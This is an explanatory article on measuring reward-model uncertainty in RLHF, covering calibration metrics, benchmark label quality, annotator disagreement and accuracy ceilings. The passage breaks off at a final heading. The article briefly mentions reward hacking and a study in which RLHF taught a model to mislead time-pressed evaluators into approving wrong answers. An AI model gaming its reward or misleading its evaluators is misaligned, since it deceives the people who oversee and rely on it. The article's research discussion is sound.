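# Label noise and annotator disagreement when testing reward-model uncertainty

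## How a reward model's uncertainty is tested

A reward model scores an AI system's answers so that the answers people prefer score higher. Developers build one because asking a person about every answer would be slow and expensive. They collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, and an annotator picks the better answer in each pair. They then train the reward model to reproduce those choices and use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

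Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained against one for long enough drifts towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, a failure called reward hacking. Many researchers therefore build reward models that output an uncertainty with each score. Developers can use this uncertainty to discount doubtful scores during training, or to decide which pairs of answers to send to annotators first. Both uses assume that the uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong. Testing that assumption requires labelled pairs, but the labels are sometimes wrong and annotators often disagree about them.

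### From scores to probabilities

Most reward models turn two scores into a probability with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two answers score r1 and r2, then

p = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

where p is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. The difference r1 − r2 is the margin. Scores of 2.1 and 1.0 give a margin of 1.1 and a p of 0.75; equal scores give 0.5. During training, the loss on each pair is −log of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator chose, so training pushes that answer's score up relative to the other.

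The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would also give 0.75, so a single score has no meaning as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

### Where an uncertainty score comes from

An uncertainty score is a number meant to be higher where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. One such score treats a small margin as high uncertainty, since a margin near zero puts p near 0.5. It needs no extra computation, but it assumes that the reward model's two scores are sound. On a kind of prompt it never met in training, a reward model can be wrong by a wide margin, and the uncertainty score will then be low. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) states that ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models provide no uncertainty at all. That is right about the scores themselves, but the margin does measure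 uncertainty about which answer wins if the scores are sound.

The most common remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models, or several output layers on top of one shared language model, and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. For example, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten reward heads on one shared Gemma model. Two ensemble members can agree on every margin but differ by a constant in every score, which would make the spread of the raw scores misleadingly large. To prevent this, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) add a training penalty that centres each member's scores on zero in *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty methods.

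A Bayesian linear head needs only one model. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers z (an embedding), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The method keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the weights instead of a single best set, so the uncertainty of a score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H is a sum over all training pairs of how the embeddings of the two answers differed. Uncertainty is therefore small along directions in which training pairs often differed, and stays large along the rest.

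Other reward models output a mean and a variance for each answer, or a range. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model to predict quantiles of an answer's rating. They then use held-out ratings to set how many gaps between quantiles an interval must span to contain the actual rating about 90% of the time. They use the interval's width as the uncertainty score.

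These methods measure two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves, which remains even if we know exactly what share of annotators would prefer each answer. Ensembles and Bayesian heads are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, while a predicted variance is usually meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if two ensemble members give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 that an annotator prefers the first answer in a pair, the variance of the label is 0.21, of which 0.20 is aleatoric and 0.01 comes from the members' disagreement.

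### The test scores on ten invented pairs

The table lists ten invented pairs. The answer that the reward model scores higher comes first in each pair, so p is never below 0.5. The gold label is the label that a test treats as correct, even if it is wrong. It is recorded as 1 if it matches the reward model's choice and 0 if it does not. The spread is the standard deviation of the margin across an ensemble.

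| Pair | Margin | p | Ensemble spread | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 |

**Accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the reward model's choice matches the gold label. Here it is 7 out of 10, or 0.70. It does not measure the model's uncertainty.

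**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If they match, about 80% of the pairs with a p near 0.8 come out as predicted. To calculate ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar p, takes the gap in each bin between the average p and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With two bins, pairs 1 to 5 have an average p of 0.88 and an observed frequency of 0.80, a gap of 0.08. Pairs 6 to 10 have an average p of 0.65 and an observed frequency of 0.60, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.065.

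The choice of bins strongly affects ECE when there is little data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1, a common choice. On the ten pairs above, that gives an ECE of 0.181, nearly three times the earlier figure, from the same predictions and labels. ECE can also be zero when the probabilities don't help distinguish safe predictions from risky ones, as it would be here for a reward model that gave its favoured answer a p of 0.70 on every pair.

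**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between p and the label. Pair 1 contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and pair 3 contributes (0.88 − 0)² = 0.774. The average over the table is 0.208. Lower is better, and a constant p of 0.5 would score 0.25.

**Log loss** is the average of −log of the probability given to the labelled answer, which is the quantity Bradley-Terry training minimises. Pair 1 contributes 0.05 and pair 3 contributes 2.12. The average is 0.608, compared with 0.693 for a model that always gives 0.5. There is no limit to how much a confident mistake can add to log loss, whereas its Brier term cannot exceed 1. If p on pair 3 had been 0.999, that pair would have contributed 6.9.

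The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, so their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. If 70% of annotators would prefer the first answer, the expected Brier score for a forecast of p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is still 0.21. The varied probabilities in the table score 0.208, hardly better than a constant forecast of 0.70 would.

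**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks cases. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly selected positive case ranks above a randomly selected negative one. For error detection, this is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

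Comparing each of the table's three errors with each of its seven correct predictions gives 21 comparisons, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the error has the higher uncertainty score. If a smaller margin counts as more uncertain, the error on pair 3 is more uncertain than two of the correct predictions, the error on pair 7 more than five, and the error on pair 9 more than six. That is 13 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.62. With the ensemble spread as the score, the count is 17 out of 21, or 0.81. The ensemble seems to detect errors better, mostly because its members disagree about pair 3, where the margin is wide.

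**Selective accuracy** is accuracy on the predictions left after setting aside the most uncertain ones. It is 4 out of 5 on the half of the pairs with the widest margins (pairs 1 to 5), and 5 out of 5 on the half with the smallest ensemble spread (pairs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6).

Pan and colleagues use a version of the same idea for numerical ratings. They rank the test items by uncertainty, keep the more certain half and measure how well the predicted ratings fit the actual ones. On UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated answers, the fit (R²) was 0.794 for the half their method kept and 0.563 for a randomly chosen half. They treat the dataset's ratings as the ground truth throughout.

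### RewardUQ as an example of current practice

Before 2026 most papers on uncertain reward models picked one method and judged it by its effect on some later task. Yang and colleagues tested four methods side by side:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust the language model itself;
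- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one model 20 times over and measures how much the implied reward varies;
- a Bayesian linear head.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million pairs. The adapter ensemble and the dropout method were too computationally demanding to run on models above 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose each method's settings using held-out UltraFeedback pairs and tested the result on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

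Each method gives every answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a fixed scaling factor. A prediction about a pair of answers counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap, so the gap between the scores must be large relative to their uncertainties. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the reward model is confident and matches the gold label, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and does not match. A good method has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate.

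To rank the methods, Yang and colleagues fold the two rates into one ranking score:

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. Suppose a reward model gets 100 of 110 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 10 wrong, two of them confidently. With α = 0, the score is 40/100 − 2/10 = 0.20. This is the rate of confidence when the model is right minus the rate when it is wrong, so it does not depend on accuracy. It is also the height of one point on the AUROC curve above the line of chance. With α = 1, the score is (40 − 2)/110 = 0.35 and depends heavily on accuracy. The study uses α = 0.2, which gives 40/102 − 2/30 = 0.33. The choice of 0.2 has no deep justification, and the researchers acknowledge that the score builds in trade-offs that may not suit every use.

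The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when they started with a model already tuned for reward modelling. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models.

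Calibration looked good in *RewardUQ*, with an expected calibration error (ECE) generally below 0.1. The study also checks the upper and lower limits that the intervals imply for p, counting an error only where the observed frequency falls outside a limit. This error was below 0.01 for two models that the researchers examined closely. The project page gives 0.04 as the maximum across all configurations, but the paper's appendix describes that limit only as typical and reports a sharp spike for the ensemble of small networks at 32 billion parameters.

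### Where the gold labels come from

All of those results are measured against RewardBench's labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, in four sections named Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. They say they lacked human preference data for most of the dataset, and they built the pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand.

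The result is more reliable in some sections than in others. Most pairs in Reasoning compare working code with buggy code, or a reference solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one, so their labels have a firm basis. In Safety, the chosen answer is a refusal when the prompt is dangerous and a helpful reply when the prompt only sounds dangerous. In Chat, many of the chosen answers simply come from a stronger model than the rejected ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Other pairs come from MT Bench, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had rated. The easy group pairs an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, and the hard group pairs a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6.

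The manual check removed about 10% of the MT Bench material. Lambert and colleagues note that most pairs in the hard group differed in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and that they kept a label as long as there was some reason for it. A reasonable annotator could well have picked the other answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) argues that the benchmark is also biased towards reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 decided some of the Chat Hard labels.

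The softer labels also count for more than their share of the pairs. Yang and colleagues follow the benchmark's standard procedure and average over the four sections, so Chat makes up a quarter of the result even though its 358 pairs are only 12% of the total. Reasoning has 1,431 pairs and gets the same weight.

RewardBench is no longer a hard test, and models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). But researchers still measure calibration on the original. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2% on it for its best model and 26.7% for a baseline, against labels that GPT-4o and humans had verified. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) also computes the ECE of reward models on a popular RLHF benchmark. Verifying labels reduces errors, but it can't settle disagreements that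 come from annotators' differing tastes rather than carelessness.

Every score in this section is computed as if the gold label were correct, so it depends on the quality of the labels as well as the reward model. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the gold label. The "observed frequency" in ECE is the frequency of gold labels, and the Brier score and log loss measure the distance from p to the gold label. AUROC, selective accuracy and the confident-true and confident-false rates all use the gold label to sort predictions into right and wrong.

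Correcting a single label can change which uncertainty method scores higher. Suppose the annotator misread pair 3 in the table and the reward model was right. Correcting that label raises the AUROC of the margin from 0.62 to 0.81 and lowers that of the ensemble spread from 0.81 to 0.69, even though the reward model's outputs are the same as before.

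## What disagreement between annotators means and what counts as the right answer

The label on pair 3 was easy to correct because the annotator had misread the answers. Many disputed labels are harder. If two annotators prefer a short answer and a third prefers a long one, there may be no mistake to correct. How a test should treat a split vote depends on why the annotators split.

### Four causes of a split vote

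Some votes are mistakes. Suppose one answer repeats the user's question word for word and the other answers it. Nearly everyone who reads both will pick the second, so a vote for the first probably came from someone who was tired or clicked the wrong button. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an annotator scored an answer that echoed the prompt 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. Careful reading seems to help, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other.

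In other cases the annotator reads carefully but can't check a fact. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of why annotators disagree, includes a pair of answers to a user who wants an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One answer recommends Pollard's rho algorithm and the other recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes. Pollard's rho factors integers and the sieve lists primes, so neither finds a generator by itself. An annotator who has never studied number theory can only choose the answer that sounds better.

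Annotators in that position tend to err in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, checked answers carefully themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and had missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. Inattention does not explain this well, since crowdworkers in the study passed more than 97% of the attention checks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and paid them more for being right. The evaluators approved 46.7% of the wrong answers from a model before RLHF and 70.2% after it, although the model had hardly become more accurate. If every annotator accepts the same false answer, their labels will be unanimous and wrong.

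A third cause is an underspecified prompt. In another of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, the user writes only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes itself, in character, as a robust and scalable server. The other prints the program's command prompt and asks what to do next. Two annotators could agree on the quality of both answers and still vote differently because they have different ideas of what the user wanted.

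Annotators can also have different tastes. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on the factors to consider, and another wrote 53 words saying it depends on the person. Some people prefer the thorough answer and others prefer the short one, and no fact about jewellery would settle their disagreement.

Asking again helps tell these causes of disagreement apart. A slip usually disappears when the same annotator sees the pair again, but a difference of taste does not. A gap in knowledge lasts until someone supplies the fact, and an ambiguity lasts until someone completes the prompt. If all annotators agree on the better answer but each slips 10% of the time, a large vote will settle near 90 to 10, so slips at that rate cannot explain a lasting 60 to 40 split. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski of a related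 task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it.

### Three candidates for the right answer

A test can treat any of three things as the right answer for a pair:

- The **hidden true answer** is the one that is better by a standard independent of the votes, such as the facts or a written safety rule. Votes are evidence about it and can be wrong.
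- The **majority label** names the answer that most of the pair's annotators picked.
- The **vote share** (q) is the proportion of a stated population who would prefer the first answer. The pair's annotators are a sample from that population.

Suppose a user asks how an aeroplane wing produces lift. The first answer explains, clearly and confidently, that air travels further over the curved top of the wing, so it must speed up to reach the back at the same time as the air below. The second answer is clumsily written but correctly says that the wing pushes air downwards and that the air on top reaches the back first. An aeronautical engineer knows that the first explanation is false, because nothing forces the two streams to meet. Suppose that 70% of lay annotators still prefer the first answer.

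Three reward models give the first answer probabilities of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.70. The table shows the squared difference between each prediction and each target, so lower is better.

| Reward model | p | True answer (target 0) | Majority label (target 1) | Lay vote share (target 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

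A different model does best on each target. Model A is the only one that picks the true answer. Model B is confidently wrong about aerodynamics but comes closest to the majority label. Model C predicts the annotators' vote split exactly, although it too favours the false answer.

The choice of target also determines what a good uncertainty score would be. Model B's prediction is wrong, so its uncertainty on this pair should be high if the target is the true answer. If the target is the majority label, the same prediction counts as correct and high uncertainty counts as a false alarm.

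Adding annotators would make the majority label less accurate here. A single lay annotator picks the false answer with probability 0.70, a majority of five with probability 0.84, and a majority of fifteen with probability 0.95. Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for trusting majorities, assumes that voters decide independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong too.

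The vote share depends on who votes. If only 5% of aeronautical engineers would prefer the first answer, then q is 0.05 in that population and model A is the best forecaster. A complete target therefore has to name the population as well as the vote share. In practice the population is often whoever the data company could hire. For one of the two datasets in Zhang and colleagues' study, that meant fluent English speakers in the United States.

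### What *Diverging Preferences* found

Until recently, outside researchers could hardly study real disagreement about AI answers, because public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or published only the combined label. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual annotators' votes for two of these datasets.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators from a pool of 189 judged each pair, marking one answer as significantly or slightly better or declaring a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and drew on roughly 1,000 crowdworkers, with three to five per pair. They scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two directly. The researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more points as a significant one.

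They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The definition excludes a pair with two slight preferences on each side, but a single strong dissenting vote out of four is enough for a pair to count.

Annotator agreement was low overall. Zhang and colleagues measured it with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means annotators agree no more than by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

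Published datasets often show less disagreement than the original annotations because some of it has been filtered out. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept only the three annotators who agreed most on each sample. In total, the researchers and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations, and kappa for helpfulness then reached 0.706. That figure is for scores of single answers, whereas the 0.389 is for preferences between two answers, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa above 0.8 on every subset after removing outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement. Testing a reward model on data like this therefore covers few of the pairs that people disagree about.

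To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Category | What differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
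| Style | Aesthetic taste | Appeal of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Knowledge assumed in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether the request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | One answer helps, one declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Manner of declining | 20% | 0% |
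| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. Refusals are a much more common cause in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a collection of harmful requests. Sorting the pairs also took judgement, and when three of the researchers independently categorised 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was only 0.59 and 0.58.

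Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence more than 75% of it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites this as evidence that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. Zhang's study does not quite support that figure, because it has no category for annotators' own mistakes. Its "errors" class covers mistakes in the AI's answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently.

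The researchers also inferred the reasons for disagreement from the text of each pair, without collecting new votes. When one answer is long and the other short, a careless click on the short one looks the same as a preference for brevity. The study gives good reason to reject the assumption that disagreement is all noise, but it doesn't measure how often annotators make mistakes, which a correction for label noise requires.

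### Whether a small margin reveals disagreement

If disagreement is common and mostly real, we might expect a reward model's uncertainty to reflect it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models, some on each pair's majority label and others on every vote as a separate example. For HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models, which predict an answer's 1–5 score directly.

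The Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels was as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. The average probability it gave its favoured answer was 0.798 on diverging pairs and 0.786 on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On the pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, it was 0.820. Training on every vote made the model less confident everywhere, but its confidence was still similar on diverging and agreed pairs, averaging 0.663 and 0.669.

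The researchers next used a small margin to detect diverging pairs. The AUROC here measures how well the margin detects these pairs instead of errors, and 0.5 is again chance. Preference accuracy is the share of individual votes that match the model's choice, so disagreement among annotators limits how high it can go.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
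|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B (ready-made) | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron 70B (ready-made) | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, every vote | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
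| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Every ordinary model has an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49. Chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.03 or more on test sets of this size, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Nemotron's 0.400 is low enough to suggest that its margins tend to be wider on the pairs annotators disagree on.

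The last three rows are distributional reward models, which predict both the average opinion of each answer and how much opinions vary. In the mean-and-variance model, each answer's reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the two rewards then also follows a bell curve, which the researchers divided into votes. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. They trained the model to match the distribution of votes. To detect disagreement, they calculated |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB), which is low when the averages are close or the spreads are large. They tuned λ on a separate set of 500 pairs.

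An invented example shows why the spread helps. Suppose two pairs of answers each have a difference of 0.2 between their mean rewards, and all the rewards are independent. If σ is 0.3 for both answers in the first pair, the model predicts that 71% of annotators will call a tie and hardly anyone will have a significant preference. If σ is 1.5 for both answers in the second pair, it predicts 19% ties, 27% significantly in favour of one answer and 21% significantly in favour of the other. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a margin of 0.2 and a p of 0.55, even though annotators barely care about the first pair and are sharply divided over the second.

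So a small margin is poor evidence that annotators disagree, and a wide margin doesn't show that they agree. A small margin may simply mean that the two answers are about equally good. Zhang and colleagues' results fit that reading. The majority-trained model's average confidence was 0.663 on pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, compared with 0.798 on diverging pairs.

In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote could do better. With enough data and a flexible enough model, p should approach the vote share, and an evenly divided pair would get a margin near zero. About 10,000 pairs were apparently not enough for the model to learn which kinds of answers divide people.

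The distributional models only partly solve the problem. Their preference accuracy stayed about the same, except with the earlier training method, which lowered it considerably. But the best of them, with an AUROC of 0.648, still ranks a diverging pair below a non-diverging one about 35% of the time. A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated ratings often form separate clusters or opposite camps, which a single mean and variance can't represent. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and does so more often when people disagree strongly.

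Gold labels from AI judges also hide disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used judging prompt and had it compare pairs of answers from MultiPref. The model chose a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement, so a test built on its verdicts would not show that people had disagreed.

### When to use a true answer and when to use a vote share

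It makes sense to assume a single right answer when something other than annotators' votes determines it. For example, whether a medicine dose is correct doesn't depend on how many people like the answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that annotators in such cases provide evidence about a fact. Developers should then choose annotators who know the subject, and one label per pair is usually enough.

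Questions covered by a safety rule can also have a single right answer, for a different reason. If a developer has written a rule about which requests to refuse, the annotator's job is to apply it as the developer would, which Coyne calls "extension." A label that contradicts the rule is therefore wrong, no matter how many annotators chose it. Coyne cites OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They screened annotators partly by checking whether the annotators agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

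But few pairs can be settled by one fact or one rule. The correct answer about lift was clumsy, and a reader who gives up halfway through learns nothing from it. Experts can say which explanation is true, but that does not settle which answer is better for the person who asked. Many conversations contain no checkable claim. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 cases by hand and found only 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Most of the other conversations were about topics such as recipes, travel or feelings.

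For questions of taste and ambiguity, the vote share is a more informative target than the majority label, which is the same whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. A developer who knows that it was 51 to 49 can have the model ask what the user meant, or offer both versions. Coyne makes a similar point about offensiveness, where the goal is to estimate the spread of opinion in the community, and a yes-or-no label discards that information.

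But votes can reveal the distribution of preferences only if annotators have preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 cases in which one person had rated two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20%. The researchers classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the items were exactly identical. In 57% the content gave no real basis for a preference, in 32% the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot, and only 9% looked like confusion or careless reading.

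These are ratings on a 100-point scale, and a 15-point shift would not always change which of two answers wins, so the figures do not give a rate of wrong votes on preference pairs. Someone who picks an answer 75% of the time may have a weak preference, which a vote share captures well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some cases, but they worry that inconsistency can push the votes in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A vote share that depends this much on the choice of annotators is an unreliable target, and collecting more votes from the same pool would not make it more valid.

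Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, even though it looks like a difference in values.

Coyne proposes asking annotators separate questions about different qualities of an answer, instead of one question about the whole. For the wing example, a developer could ask engineers which explanation is correct and ask lay readers which is easier to follow. The reward model's uncertainty could then be tested separately on each question, using the true answer for the first and the share of readers who chose each explanation for the second. Someone would still have to decide how much clarity should count against accuracy, which Coyne leaves open.

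## How annotator agreement limits measured accuracy

Even some engineers judging which explanation of lift is correct will misread an answer or click the wrong button. A reward model that always picks the correct answer is marked wrong whenever the gold label is wrong, so its measured accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. Researchers usually estimate that ceiling from how often annotators agree. The ceiling is usually higher than the agreement rate, by an amount that depends on how the disagreement is spread across the answer pairs and whose votes determine the gold label.

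### When every label has the same chance of being wrong

The simplest model of label noise supposes that every pair has a hidden true answer and that each annotator independently reports the wrong one with probability e, the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If annotators are right more often than wrong, solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

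*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper, reports that its researchers agreed with each other on 73% of the pairs of summaries they compared, a typical rate for preference data. If two annotators err independently, each with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 73% then gives e ≈ 0.161, so each annotator is right about 84% of the time.

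A reward model with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a flip rate e of 0.161, a perfect model scores 0.839, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.703, and a model that guesses scores 0.5. Noise therefore pulls every score towards 0.5 and multiplies the differences between models by 1 − 2e, which is 0.678 here. If one reward model is five points more accurate than another, the test will show a lead of about 3.4 points. Inverting the formula recovers the true accuracy only if the flip rate is the same on every pair.

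### Why the agreement rate does not fix the ceiling

Suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Two annotators then agree on all of the 46% and half of the 54%, which is again 73%. No model can predict the random choices better than chance, so the best possible accuracy against one new label is 46% + 27% = 73%, eleven points lower than before.

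If a share q of annotators would prefer one answer in a pair, the best guess is the answer that more of them would prefer, and it matches a fresh vote with probability max(q, 1 − q). The general ceiling on measured accuracy is the average of this probability over all pairs. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the complement of this ceiling, the average of min(q, 1 − q), called the Bayes error.

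The agreement rate does narrow the ceiling to a range. Let d = |2q − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous pair. Two annotators agree on the pair with probability (1 + d²)/2, and the best guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2. Since d² is never larger than d, the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. And since the average of d² is at least the square of the average d, the ceiling can't be higher than it is under constant noise. At 73% agreement it must lie between 0.73 and 0.839, and the two examples above are the extremes. (All of this assumes a model that sees only the prompt and the answers. One that also knew who was voting could learn that person's tastes and do better.)

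A third vote per pair does not help locate the ceiling within that range. Two annotators agree with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3q(1 − q), so the agreement rate determines the unanimity rate whatever the mix of pairs. If agreement is 73%, unanimity is always 59.5%.

A more informative test is whether a majority of annotators agrees with an outsider more often than a single annotator does. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time on one subset of the data, and the most common label among three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If researchers make as many mistakes as annotators, agreement should rise to 78% under constant noise, where the error rate is the same for every pair. It should not rise if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and label the rest at random. The dataset therefore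 looks closer to constant noise, although the noise did vary with difficulty, since researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the pairs, agreement reached about 95%, which suggests that many of the original disagreements were oversights, although discussion can also make people conform.

### Ceilings against one annotator and against a majority

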